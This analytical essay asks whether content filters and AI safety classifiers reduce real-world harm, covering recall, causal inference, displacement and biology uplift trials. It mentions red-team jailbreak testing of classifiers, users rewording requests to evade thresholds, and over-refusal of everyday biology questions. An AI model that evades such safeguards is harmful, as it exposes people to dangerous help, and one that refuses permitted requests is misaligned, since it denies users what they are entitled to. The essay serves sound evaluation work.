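# Do Content Filters Reduce Real-World Harm? The Evidence and How to Measure It

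## What a content filter does and what its developers measure

A content filter stops a post or an AI model's answer from reaching users once a program or a person has judged it harmful. Social media companies filter what their users publish, and AI developers filter both what people ask a model and what it writes back. Many of the targets are the same, including threats, sexual images of children, encouragement of suicide, and instructions for making weapons.

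Content filters are meant to reduce downstream harm, which is injury or loss to people that results from the content. A bomb recipe, for example, causes no such harm until someone acts on it. Developers publish detailed figures on how well their filters recognise such recipes, but much less on whether fewer bombs go off as a result. Several steps lie between recognising a recipe and preventing a bombing, and developers can't observe most of them.

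### Where the filters sit

An AI service can intervene at several points. It can use classifiers, which are programs that score content for some type of harm, and block content whose score passes a set threshold. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, describes input classifiers, which score the user's request before the model answers it, and output classifiers, which score the answer. Because users are waiting for their answer, a service may run a small, fast classifier live and use a slower, more accurate one to search the logs afterwards.

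The model itself is also a layer, because developers train it to refuse certain requests. It writes these refusals itself, with no separate program involved. A developer can change a classifier's threshold without changing the model, but changing what the model refuses usually takes more training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computer, runs it without the developer's classifiers.

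Other measures act on users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its model Astra, lists trained refusals, classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption", which broadly means finding abusive users after the fact and cutting them off. OpenAI also sets a stricter boundary for accounts it considers higher risk. Anthropic instead selects for beneficial use. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

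A block does not always end in a refusal. When a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. The user still gets an answer, but from a model less skilled in biology.

On a social platform, the content already exists and may already have readers. The company can remove a post, down-rank it (leave it up but show it to fewer people), or ban the account. Some platform filters don't score uploads but compare them with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, which, as François and colleagues point out, doesn't cover new and synthetic images. The bigger difference is that removing a post mostly keeps it from people who never asked for it, while a filter on an AI service mostly withholds something a person has just requested. That person is probably more likely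 to look elsewhere.

### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Two numbers describe how well a classifier sorts content. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a service that receives 100 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones.

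| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged | Recall | Harmless requests flagged | False positive rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98 | 98% | 2,000 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 90 | 90% | 200 | 0.2% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 60% | 20 | 0.02% | 75% |

The figure in the last column of the first row is so poor because harmful requests are rare. Even with a false positive rate of 2%, about nineteen in twenty flags are for harmless users. One way to deal with this is to set the number of false alarms first and accept whatever recall results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compared how much harmful material got past each one.

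Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that misuse in that field could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average across all subjects. The rate was much higher in some subjects. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article published by deeplearning.ai, reports that Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, met refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and in its own testing the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Unlike moving a threshold, retraining can make a classifier catch more dangerous content and block less harmless content at the same time. It is hard to tell from outside whether that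 happened here, because Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still generally fires on dangerous content but gives no recall figure.

### What developers report

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a good example of current reporting, describes a filter that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter checks every exchange with a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little computing. It passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier, and a weighted mix of the two scores determines whether they are blocked. The whole system needs roughly a fortieth of the computing used by the team's earlier single classifier.

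To test it, Cunningham and colleagues had people try to extract detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one "high-risk vulnerability", a method that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight. The team also ran the system on a month of live traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

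That last figure is a flag rate. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, it puts a rough ceiling on the false positive rate, but it can't be used to estimate recall because nobody knows how many dangerous requests that month's traffic contained.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers replaced all-or-nothing refusal with training that rewards the most helpful answer the safety rules allow. Each practice answer is scored from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores, so an answer that scores zero for safety gets no reward, however helpful it is. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking this way. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, it gave safe answers more often than the older o3, by 9 percentage points where the user's purpose was unclear and by 10 where it was malicious.

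Those two models differ in more than their safety training, so the team also trained a pair that differed only in that respect. In this pair, the gain was mostly in helpfulness. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

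One of their tests comes close to the question of harm. A grading model rated each unsafe answer by how severe the resulting harm could be and how likely it was. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderate or high, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The grading model had only the text, so its likelihood ratings are estimates that nobody checked against what people did. Neither of these two papers measured injuries or crimes, or was designed to.

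More recent documents report the same kind of measurement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful test requests when developers accessed it directly, and to 99.53% in the consumer app, where it has standing safety instructions. It wrongly refused 0% of benign requests with direct access and 0.34% in the app. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber misuse tests, up from 59% for its predecessor.

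Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, measure how often harmful answers reach the user's screen. They used 1,250 test conversations, deliberately heavy in harmful material, and applied the same filter to the requests, the answers, both or neither. With no filter, 3.68% of the conversations ended with the user seeing a harmful answer. Filtering the answers cut this to 2.40%, filtering the requests to 1.28%, and filtering both to 0.96%. But filtering the requests blocked half of all conversations, while filtering the answers blocked about a tenth. None of these rates would hold in ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are far rarer. Of the 46 harmful answers the models produced, the filter on answers missed 30 at its standard threshold, a recall of about 35%.

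Hu and colleagues argue that a developer should judge the whole pipeline by what users end up seeing, and use the accuracy of any one component to diagnose problems. That seems right, but what users see is still only an indirect measure of real-world harm, such as injury.

### From a blocked request to an averted harm

A simple formula puts the remaining steps in order:

**harms averted = N × r × (1 − s) × c − harms the filter causes**

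N is the number of harmful requests in some period, and r is the share of them that the system blocks in live use. The substitution share, s, is the fraction of blocked requests for which people then get equivalent help elsewhere, from another model, a search engine or a forum. The last term, c, is the drop in the probability of harm when the person doesn't get equivalent help anywhere. It is usually small, because most people who make a harmful request never act on the answer, and some who do act would have managed without it.

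In an invented example, there are 10,000 harmful requests, r = 0.95, s = 0.8 and c = 0.001. The filter blocks 9,500 requests, 1,900 of the people blocked fail to find a substitute, and the filter prevents 1.9 harmful events, leaving the subtraction aside for now. Raising r to 0.99 increases the number of events prevented to 1.98, and even a perfect filter would prevent only 2.0. If r stays at 0.95 but s falls to 0.6 because good substitutes are harder to find, the number doubles to 3.8.

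A developer can best approximate r on its own computers, while s and c depend on what people do after they close the window. Studies of displacement try to estimate s, but an outcome of one or two events is too small to find in ordinary crime or health statistics. Developers do make informal claims about substitution. Anthropic justified its broad biology filter by saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", which amounts to claiming that s is low. In the system card, it excused some overly specific answers about grooming tactics because protective literature already contains the same detail, which implies that s is close to one. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with a measured value of s.

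Even r can overstate how much harm a filter prevents, because recall on a test set is an average over requests that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Suppose that 9,900 of the 10,000 requests come from curious people who would never hurt anyone. The other 100 come from people who intend harm, and losing the help cuts the probability of harm by 10 percentage points for each of them. The average c is still 0.001. Suppose also that the people who intend harm try harder to get around the filter, so it stops 95.5% of the curious requests but only half of the dangerous ones. The overall block rate is still about 95%, but the filter averts 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0 harms instead of 1.9. Repeated attempts also make the filter less effective. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 40% of the time.

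The harm a filter causes has to be subtracted from the harm it averts. A false positive may only irritate a user, but the requests that Fable 5's first biology filter caught included everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. François and colleagues note that a stock refusal can itself do harm in a high-risk situation, and that early versions of one widely used toxicity classifier scored comments as more toxic for containing words like "Muslim" or "gay". Because harmless requests so heavily outnumber harmful ones, even a low false positive rate matters. If there were 10 million harmless requests alongside the 10,000 harmful ones, and the filter blocked 0.05% of the harmless ones, 5,000 people would go without an answer. If one in 2,500 of those people came to harm as a result, the filter would cause 2 harms while averting 1.9. These numbers are invented too, and the true rate might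 be far lower, but accuracy figures alone can't show whether a filter averts more harm than it causes.

### Accuracy as a surrogate measure

A surrogate measure is something easy to count that stands in for the outcome of interest. Medicine relies on such measures constantly, but they can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a randomised trial found more deaths among patients taking either of two of these drugs than among those on placebo.

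Recall is a surrogate in the same sense, and the formula indicates when to trust it. If a developer compares two versions of a filter on the same type of content, with the same users in the same month, N, s and c will be much the same for both. The version with the higher r should then avert more harm, provided that it catches more of the serious requests and doesn't do more damage of its own. That is a reasonable basis for choosing between classifiers, but it doesn't show how much more harm the better one averts, and if s is close to one the difference may be practically nothing. Comparisons between types of harm are less reliable, and so are comparisons across years, since a new open-weight model can suddenly raise s without any change in the filter's recall. Recall can be used to estimate a number of injuries only if somebody has measured both in comparable circumstances and found that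 they are correlated.

The surrogate can also move in the opposite direction from real-world harm. Anthropic found that questions about illegal drugs accounted for most of the gap between Fable 5.1's score on harmful requests and the higher scores of recent models. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injection but described how to make injecting safer. Under grading that Anthropic calls deliberately conservative, many answers like this failed because of their procedural detail, though many also discouraged drug use. The grade doesn't measure whether such answers lead to more or fewer injuries among drug users. Hu and colleagues found the reverse problem when they used a second model to rewrite blocked answers so that they would pass the filter. Human reviewers labelled all 117 rewrites shown in the main test safe and relevant. In a separate review of rewritten answers, the team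 found that some rewrites in conversations touching on self-harm had dropped a crisis line that the original included.

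## Why prevented harm is hard to count

Counting injuries directly would avoid the problems of surrogate measures, but a prevented injury leaves no record. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for ways to hurt themselves, is refused, and is safe a year later. The refusal may have protected them, or they might not have acted anyway. A researcher could tell which only by knowing what the same person would have done if the chatbot had answered.

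### One person, two possible outcomes

Statisticians describe this problem using two potential outcomes for each person: Y(1), what happens with the filter, and Y(0), what happens without it. The filter's effect on that person is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because only one outcome happens and the other, called the counterfactual, does not. Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". The statistician Donald Rubin called a full list of both outcomes for everyone the Science Table, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that a researcher can see only half of it.

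Here is such a table for four invented users.

| User | Harmed with the filter? | Harmed without it? | Filter was | What a researcher sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | On | No harm |
| B | No | No | On | No harm |
| C | Yes | Yes | Off | Harm |
| D | Yes | No | Off | No harm |

The filter protects A and makes no difference to B or C. It would hurt D, perhaps by cutting off a conversation that was helping. Applied to all four people, it would prevent one harm and cause another, so its average effect is zero. But a researcher who compares the two filtered users with the two unfiltered ones finds no harm in the first pair and one case in the second, and may well conclude that the filter works. The records for A and B also look the same, although the filter protected only A.

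Holland's statistical solution is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on each individual. If some people have the filter and others don't, each group's average outcome can be used to estimate what the average for everyone would have been under that condition. This works only if the two groups would have had similar average outcomes under the same condition, and with content filters they usually wouldn't.

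### Obstacles to a fair comparison

People who trigger a filter differ from people who don't. *Econometric Methods for Program Evaluation* (Abadie and Cattaneo, 2018) splits the raw difference between two such groups into the true effect on the treated group and a bias term, which is the gap that would have existed anyway. Suppose that 2% of the people who trigger a self-harm filter would have injured themselves within a year without it, and that the filter lowers this to 1.5%. If the rate among everyone else is 0.1%, people who trigger the filter are still fifteen times as likely to injure themselves. The filter reduces their rate by 0.5 percentage points, but the bias is 1.9 points in the other direction, so the raw comparison makes the filter look harmful. Selection can also make a filter look more effective than it is. For example, a parent who switches on an optional filter for a child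 probably supervises that child more closely in other ways too.

Blocking one user can also affect other people. Someone who can't get an answer may ask a friend whose account has no filter, or may find a way round the filter and post it publicly. On social platforms, the effect can spread to the user's followers. Müller and Schwarz found that after Twitter suspended Donald Trump's account, the toxicity of his followers' tweets dropped by around 25% compared with a representative sample of US users. The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, describes this result in its 2024 review, *Evaluation in Online Safety*.

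The two-outcome table is incomplete when there are spillovers like this. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out that if anyone's treatment can affect anyone else, each person in a group of N has 2^N potential outcomes. With only 20 users, that is more than a million for each of them. Researchers therefore usually assume that a person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. But if filtered users get answers from unfiltered friends, the two groups become more alike, and the filter looks weaker than it would be if everyone had it.

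Better detection can raise the number of recorded incidents even when the true number is falling. Suppose that users post 1,000 abusive messages a month and a classifier with 50% recall records 500 of them. The platform switches to a classifier with 80% recall, and users respond by posting only 800. The platform now records 640, which is 28% more than before, although abuse has fallen by 20%.

POP Center's *Step 12*, part of a guide to problem-oriented policing, describes a similar problem in Newport News, Virginia, in the mid-1980s. After a police crackdown closed a street-corner marijuana market, some officers said that the dealers had simply moved to a nearby corner. Others looked more closely and found that the dealers there sold heroin, that none of the marijuana offenders were among them, and that the heroin market was the older of the two. The police had probably just started paying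 attention to it.

When researchers use a classifier to count harm, its errors affect their results. Ofcom tested two classifiers on labelled social media comments. Google's Perspective, the one researchers use most, missed most of the hate speech, and error rates varied with the ethnic group targeted. Random errors make a real effect harder to detect, while systematic errors can produce a false one. In a study Ofcom reviews, Chancellor and colleagues found that Instagram communities promoting eating disorders changed their vocabulary to get round moderation, so a classifier that detected only the old words would have recorded an improvement.

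Timing is another problem, because companies often add filters in the middle of a scandal. After news of a death linked to a chatbot, parents check their children's phones, some users leave, and journalists look for similar cases, all in the same month the new filter goes live. Even without publicity, a filter added after an unusually bad month will tend to look effective because of regression to the mean. If a service averages ten serious incidents a month and adds a filter after a month with eighteen, the next month will probably be closer to ten even if the filter does nothing.

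The cleanest way to solve most of these problems is to switch the filter off for a random half of users, but that may be unethical. A developer who believes that a filter prevents suicides can't easily justify removing it for a million people to find out how many it prevents. The objection is weaker when nobody knows whether the filter helps, since a measure that seems helpful can do harm, as the heart drugs did. But this assumes that the people at risk can consent. Users might agree to a trial of self-harm filters, but the child in an abuse image or the people near a bomb would have no say in a trial of the filters meant to protect them.

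### Rare outcomes

Even a fair comparison may include too few people to show an effect. Suicide is a useful example because it is one of the more common severe outcomes that filters target, and governments count it carefully. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives a US rate of 13.7 per 100,000 people in 2024, adjusted for age. Garnett and Zehner (2025), in *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*, put the 2023 rate at 14.1 and found no significant change since 2018. A reasonable round figure is therefore 14 per 100,000 a year.

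Suppose that a filter lowers the rate by 10%, to 12.6 per 100,000. A developer wants a trial with 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, under the usual rule that a false alarm should occur no more than 5% of the time. The number of people needed in each arm of the trial is

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the yearly probabilities of suicide without and with the filter, 1.96 comes from the 5% rule, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.00014 and p₂ = 0.000126, the first term is 7.84, the bracket is about 0.000266, and the squared difference is 0.000000000196. The trial would therefore need about 10.6 million people per arm, followed for a year. Using KFF's rate of 13.7 per 100,000 instead of 14 raises this to about 10.9 million.

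The expected number of deaths shows why the groups must be so large. In two groups of 10.6 million, we would expect about 1,484 suicides without the filter and 1,336 with it, a difference of 148. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 53, the square root of their sum. The expected difference is 2.8 times that, which is just enough to detect. In smaller groups, the expected difference would shrink faster than the variation due to chance.

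Halving the effect a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs. Detecting a 5% fall in suicides takes about 44 million people per arm, and detecting a 1% fall takes 1.1 billion. A 1% fall is probably more realistic for a self-harm filter, because most users never trigger it. If 1% of users trigger it in a given year and their suicide rate is ten times the average, they account for a tenth of all suicides among users. Preventing one in ten of those deaths would lower the overall rate by only 1%. A developer could run a much smaller trial by randomising only the people who trigger the filter, at the moment they trigger it. Because their suicide rate is higher, detecting a 10% fall among them would take about 1.06 million people per arm. That is still a huge trial, and every participant would be at raised risk.

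National statistics don't solve the problem either. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 suicides in 2024 and a provisional 48,789 in 2025. A filter that prevented 1% of them would save about 490 people a year. But the annual count fell by about 650 between 2022 and 2024, and KFF suggests that the 988 crisis line and distance from the pandemic may have contributed. The total alone couldn't show how many deaths a filter had prevented.

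A trial can include fewer people if it measures a more common outcome, such as suicide attempts instead of deaths. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, compare about 49,000 suicide deaths in 2024 with an estimated 2.9 million people aged 12 and over who reported an attempt, roughly 59 times as many. If attempts are 59 times as common as deaths among a service's users, the trial needs about 180,000 people per arm to detect a 10% fall in attempts. The count of attempts is less certain, because researchers have to ask people about them and some will not reply. A filter that reduces attempts also may not reduce deaths by the same proportion.

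For the rarest harms, there may be no events to compare. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that stops using heart monitors for low-risk patients and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. The risk is evidently low, but 100 patients without an arrest don't prove it is zero. If each of n patients has the same probability p of an event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% bound on the risk. The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and this result is called the rule of three. For the hospital, the bound is 3%, or about one patient in 33.

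The same reasoning applies to the argument that a weapons filter must be working because no attack has happened. Three years without an attack are compatible, at the 95% level, with an underlying rate as high as one attack a year. Attacks may also be so rare that three years without one would be likely even with no filter. If the unfiltered rate were one attack in twenty years, the chance of no attacks in three years would be about 86%. A perfect filter would raise that chance to 100%, so the absence of attacks is only weak evidence that the filter works. The rule of three also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is hard to believe when each new model can do more than the last.

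An upper bound on the risk of attack should be based on how many capable people tried. A company with a billion users and no attacks might use the rule of three to claim an upper bound of three in a billion per user. But if only 20 of those users seriously intended an attack, the same rule gives an upper bound of about 15% for each of them, and the company doesn't know who the 20 are.

### How researchers estimate the missing outcome

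In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the filter. Assignment is therefore unrelated to people's potential outcomes, so the bias term that Abadie and Cattaneo describe disappears on average, and the difference between the groups estimates the filter's effect. A developer can run such a trial by temporarily withholding a change from a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout. The main assumption is that the groups don't affect each other. Some filtered users will turn to another service, but the result will correctly include that displacement if the researcher tracks what happens to people, and not only what they do on the developer's site. A trial still can't show how the effect varies from person to person. An average effect of zero may mean that the filter did nothing, or that it helped some users and hurt as many others, as in the four-person table.

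Difference-in-differences suits a law or company policy that affects one group and leaves another alone. Suppose a country requires filters and its rate of some injury falls from 50 to 40 per 100,000, while the rate in a neighbour without the law falls from 30 to 27. The first country's rate fell by 10 and the neighbour's by 3, so the estimated effect of the law is a fall of 7. This estimate assumes common trends, meaning that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the law. Abadie and Cattaneo point out that this assumption depends on the scale used to measure change. The neighbour's rate fell by 10%. If the first country's rate would also have fallen by 10% without the law, it would have dropped to 45, and the law's effect would be a fall of only 5.

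Researchers can test the assumption by looking for an effect where there should be none. Gruber studied how mandatory maternity benefits in some US states changed the wages of married women of childbearing age. He made the same comparison for single men and women over 40, whom the benefits should not have affected. For a filter that covers only teenagers, adults could serve the same purpose. If the method finds an "effect" on adults too, something other than the filter influenced the results.

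When no single neighbour is a good match, researchers can use a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several unaffected places. They choose the weights so that the average resembles the affected place before the change. To study a sudden wave of Cuban immigration to Miami, Card compared the city with a combination of Atlanta, Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa–St. Petersburg. The synthetic control method makes that kind of choice by explicit calculation. It assumes that, without the change, the average would have continued to track the affected place. A scandal that hit only the affected place in the same month as the change would distort the estimate.

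Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a filter's threshold. If a platform removes comments that score 0.60 or more, people whose comments score 0.59 and 0.61 are probably much alike, but only the second group has comments removed. A sudden jump in later behaviour at the threshold is an estimate of the effect of removal. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West used Facebook's automatic thresholds in this way. Ofcom explains that they needed over 400 million comments to find enough people close to the threshold.

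The estimate is reliable only if people can't precisely control which side of the threshold their requests fall on. This condition fails when chatbot users keep rewording a request until it gets through, because the requests just below the threshold then come disproportionately from the most persistent users. An unusually large number of scores just below the threshold is a warning sign of this. The estimate also applies only to borderline content, and the most dangerous requests may score far above the threshold.

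A case report follows one event in detail. Investigators might find, for example, that a man asked a chatbot for help with a bomb, was refused, and then abandoned the plan. They then have to judge what he would have done without the refusal. Holland gives the example of someone who flicks a light switch and feels sure they have seen what happens both with and without the flick. That confidence depends on assuming that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Such an assumption seems safe about a room, but much less safe about what a person would have done. A good case report can show that something is possible but not how often it happens, especially since abandoned attacks, unlike successful ones, usually aren't investigated.

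Most of these methods need data that only the company holds. Ofcom considers the lack of an unaffected control group the main difficulty for outside researchers. They can't assign a platform's safety measures at random unless the platform cooperates, and companies reveal little about changes that could serve as natural experiments. Ofcom adds that companies may keep some of this secret deliberately, to stop bad actors from learning how to get round the measures.

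### What theories of displacement predict

Criminologists have long argued about how offenders respond to a blocked opportunity for crime. POP Center lists five kinds of displacement: offenders may change the place, the time, the target, the method or the type of crime. Someone blocked by an AI service could similarly change the place by trying another model, or the method by rewording the request. CREST's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures* describes a case in which different people became offenders. After the port of Rotterdam improved its security, port employees began helping cocaine traffickers get past the checks. A filter that exempts vetted professionals could likewise give offenders a reason to recruit one.

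Older theories predicted that offenders would replace every blocked crime with another. They assumed that offenders' motivation fixes the amount of crime, and that the surroundings affect only where and how it happens. Clarke and Weisburd call this the dispositional view in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*. In routine activity theory, by contrast, the amount of crime depends on suitable targets and capable guardians as much as on likely offenders, so removing targets should reduce crime even if the offenders stay the same.

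Rational choice theory falls between the two and predicts partial replacement. It holds that offenders switch only if an alternative offers roughly the same rewards without disproportionate effort or risk. *Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) bases such predictions on "choice-structuring properties", the features that make an offence attractive to a particular person. After Germany introduced motorcycle helmet laws, for example, motorcycle thefts fell without a substantial shift to cars or bicycles. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither offers the same thrill, and that a bicycle won't take a thief as far.

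A filter might reduce harm beyond the service that uses it. Clarke and Weisburd call this diffusion of benefits, and attribute it partly to deterrence, when offenders overestimate a measure's reach. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The other mechanism is discouragement, when offenders decide that a crime is no longer worth the effort. On one British housing estate, removing coin-fed gas and electricity meters from homes that had already been burgled seems to have protected the other homes too, because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash. Clarke and Weisburd were arguing for more attention to such benefits, and they drew on studies in which researchers had found them by accident, so their examples don't show how common diffusion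 is.

For AI filters, the rational choice account seems the most useful because it relates the substitution share to the effort and risk of switching, which researchers can examine. Trying a second chatbot takes seconds, and someone using an open-weight model on a private computer has little reason to fear detection. The substitution share is therefore probably high for ordinary information that many models will provide. It should be lower if only one or two models can give the help, or if the request is impulsive and the impulse passes quickly. Deterrence could work if users who lose an account come to believe that every service is watching, but they can easily test that belief.

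The theories also matter for study design, because displacement and diffusion both contaminate comparison groups. In the invented example below, people commit 100 harmful acts a year with help from one service and another 100 with help from elsewhere. The service then adds a filter that reduces the acts committed with its help to 40 a year. A researcher runs a difference-in-differences study, using the acts committed with help from elsewhere as the comparison group.

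| Prediction | With help from the filtered service | With help from elsewhere | True change in total | Researcher's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 100 → 40 | 100 → 160 | 0 | −120 |
| Half replaced | 100 → 40 | 100 → 130 | −30 | −90 |
| No replacement | 100 → 40 | 100 → 100 | −60 | −60 |
| Wider fall | 100 → 40 | 100 → 90 | −70 | −50 |

The estimates rank the filters in reverse order of effectiveness. The filter that prevents nothing looks the most effective, because every act that moves elsewhere counts as both a fall on the filtered service and a rise in the comparison group. The filter whose benefits spread to the comparison group looks the least effective. Clarke and Weisburd mention a possible real case of this second error, in which thefts and robberies fell both at London Underground stations with new cameras and at nearby stations without them, and the evaluators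 treated the fall at the nearby stations as a coincidence.

A better study would compare against a group that blocked users are unlikely to join, and separately count what happens at the likely alternatives. But even that count can miss a great deal. The criminologist Ken Pease argued that if some burglars turn to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, "even total displacement would be undetectable", because each increase would be too small to distinguish from normal variation in crime rates. Blocked users could scatter in the same way across dozens of models, search engines and private chats. So a researcher who checks the most obvious alternative and finds no increase has not shown that people gave up.

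## Trials of whether AI access makes harmful tasks easier

Researchers can't count attacks that were prevented, but they can test whether AI access makes the steps leading up to an attack easier. They give some people an AI model and others only the internet, set everyone the same task, and compare how many succeed. They call the gain over existing tools "uplift". Most published trials are about biology, because developers worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

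### Why uplift sets a ceiling

A filter can't prevent more harm than the model would have added. Even if it blocks every harmful request and nobody finds a substitute, people can still do whatever they could have done without the model. Suppose 10 in 100 would-be attackers succeed with a model's help, and 7 would succeed with only the internet. A perfect filter would prevent 3 of those 10 attacks.

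Let p₁ be the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it. The risk ratio (RR) is p₁/p₀.

**largest share of successes a filter could prevent = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ = 1 − 1/RR**

If the model doubles the success rate, a filter can prevent at most half of the successes, and if the model doesn't change the rate, a filter can't prevent any. For people who would really try, the difference p₁ − p₀ also estimates c, the last term in the earlier formula for harms averted.

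Deployed filters fall short of the ceiling because some requests get through and some blocked people find equivalent help. With the earlier invented values of r = 0.95 and s = 0.8, a filter with a ceiling of 30% would achieve about 6%.

The ceiling can also be too low, because it assumes that the same number of people try with and without the model. If the model led twice as many people to try, and made each of them 1.42 times as likely to succeed, a perfect filter could prevent 65% of successes instead of 30%. The developer may also respond to a blocked request by banning the user or alerting the police, which could stop an attack that needed no AI help.

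### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of hands-on laboratory work so far. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

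Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five harmless tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three made up the "core sequence": growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate by itself. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

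The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the help that a filter would have blocked.

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, also reports success rates for each task.

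| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and the group with AI models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on that task was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. But that comparison excludes everyone who attended fewer sessions, so it loses some of the protection of random assignment. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

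The trial had little statistical power for its main question. The team had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. So few participants finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The team then ran an analysis it had not planned in advance, combining all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. This produced estimated risk ratios, which the formula converts into ceilings. The ratio was 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 for the core sequence as a whole (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

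| | Lower bound | Central estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical task: risk ratio | 0.74 | 1.42 | 2.62 |
| Typical task: largest share a filter could prevent | None | 30% | 62% |
| Core sequence: risk ratio | 0.69 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Core sequence: largest share a filter could prevent | None | 24% | 57% |

The central estimates suggest that a filter on these models could have prevented at most a quarter to a third of novices' successes. At the upper bounds, about two in five successes would still have occurred with a perfect filter. At the lower bounds, the models made novices less likely to succeed, so a filter that blocked their use would have helped attackers.

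The ceiling for one task can understate the ceiling for a whole project, because small gains can compound. If a project had three independent steps and a model made success at each one 1.42 times as likely, overall success would be 2.9 times as likely and the ceiling would be 65%. The estimate for the core sequence doesn't show this effect, but its interval is too wide to rule out substantial compounding. The trial also supplied the laboratory and all the materials, so it didn't test whether a model would help a real attacker obtain them.

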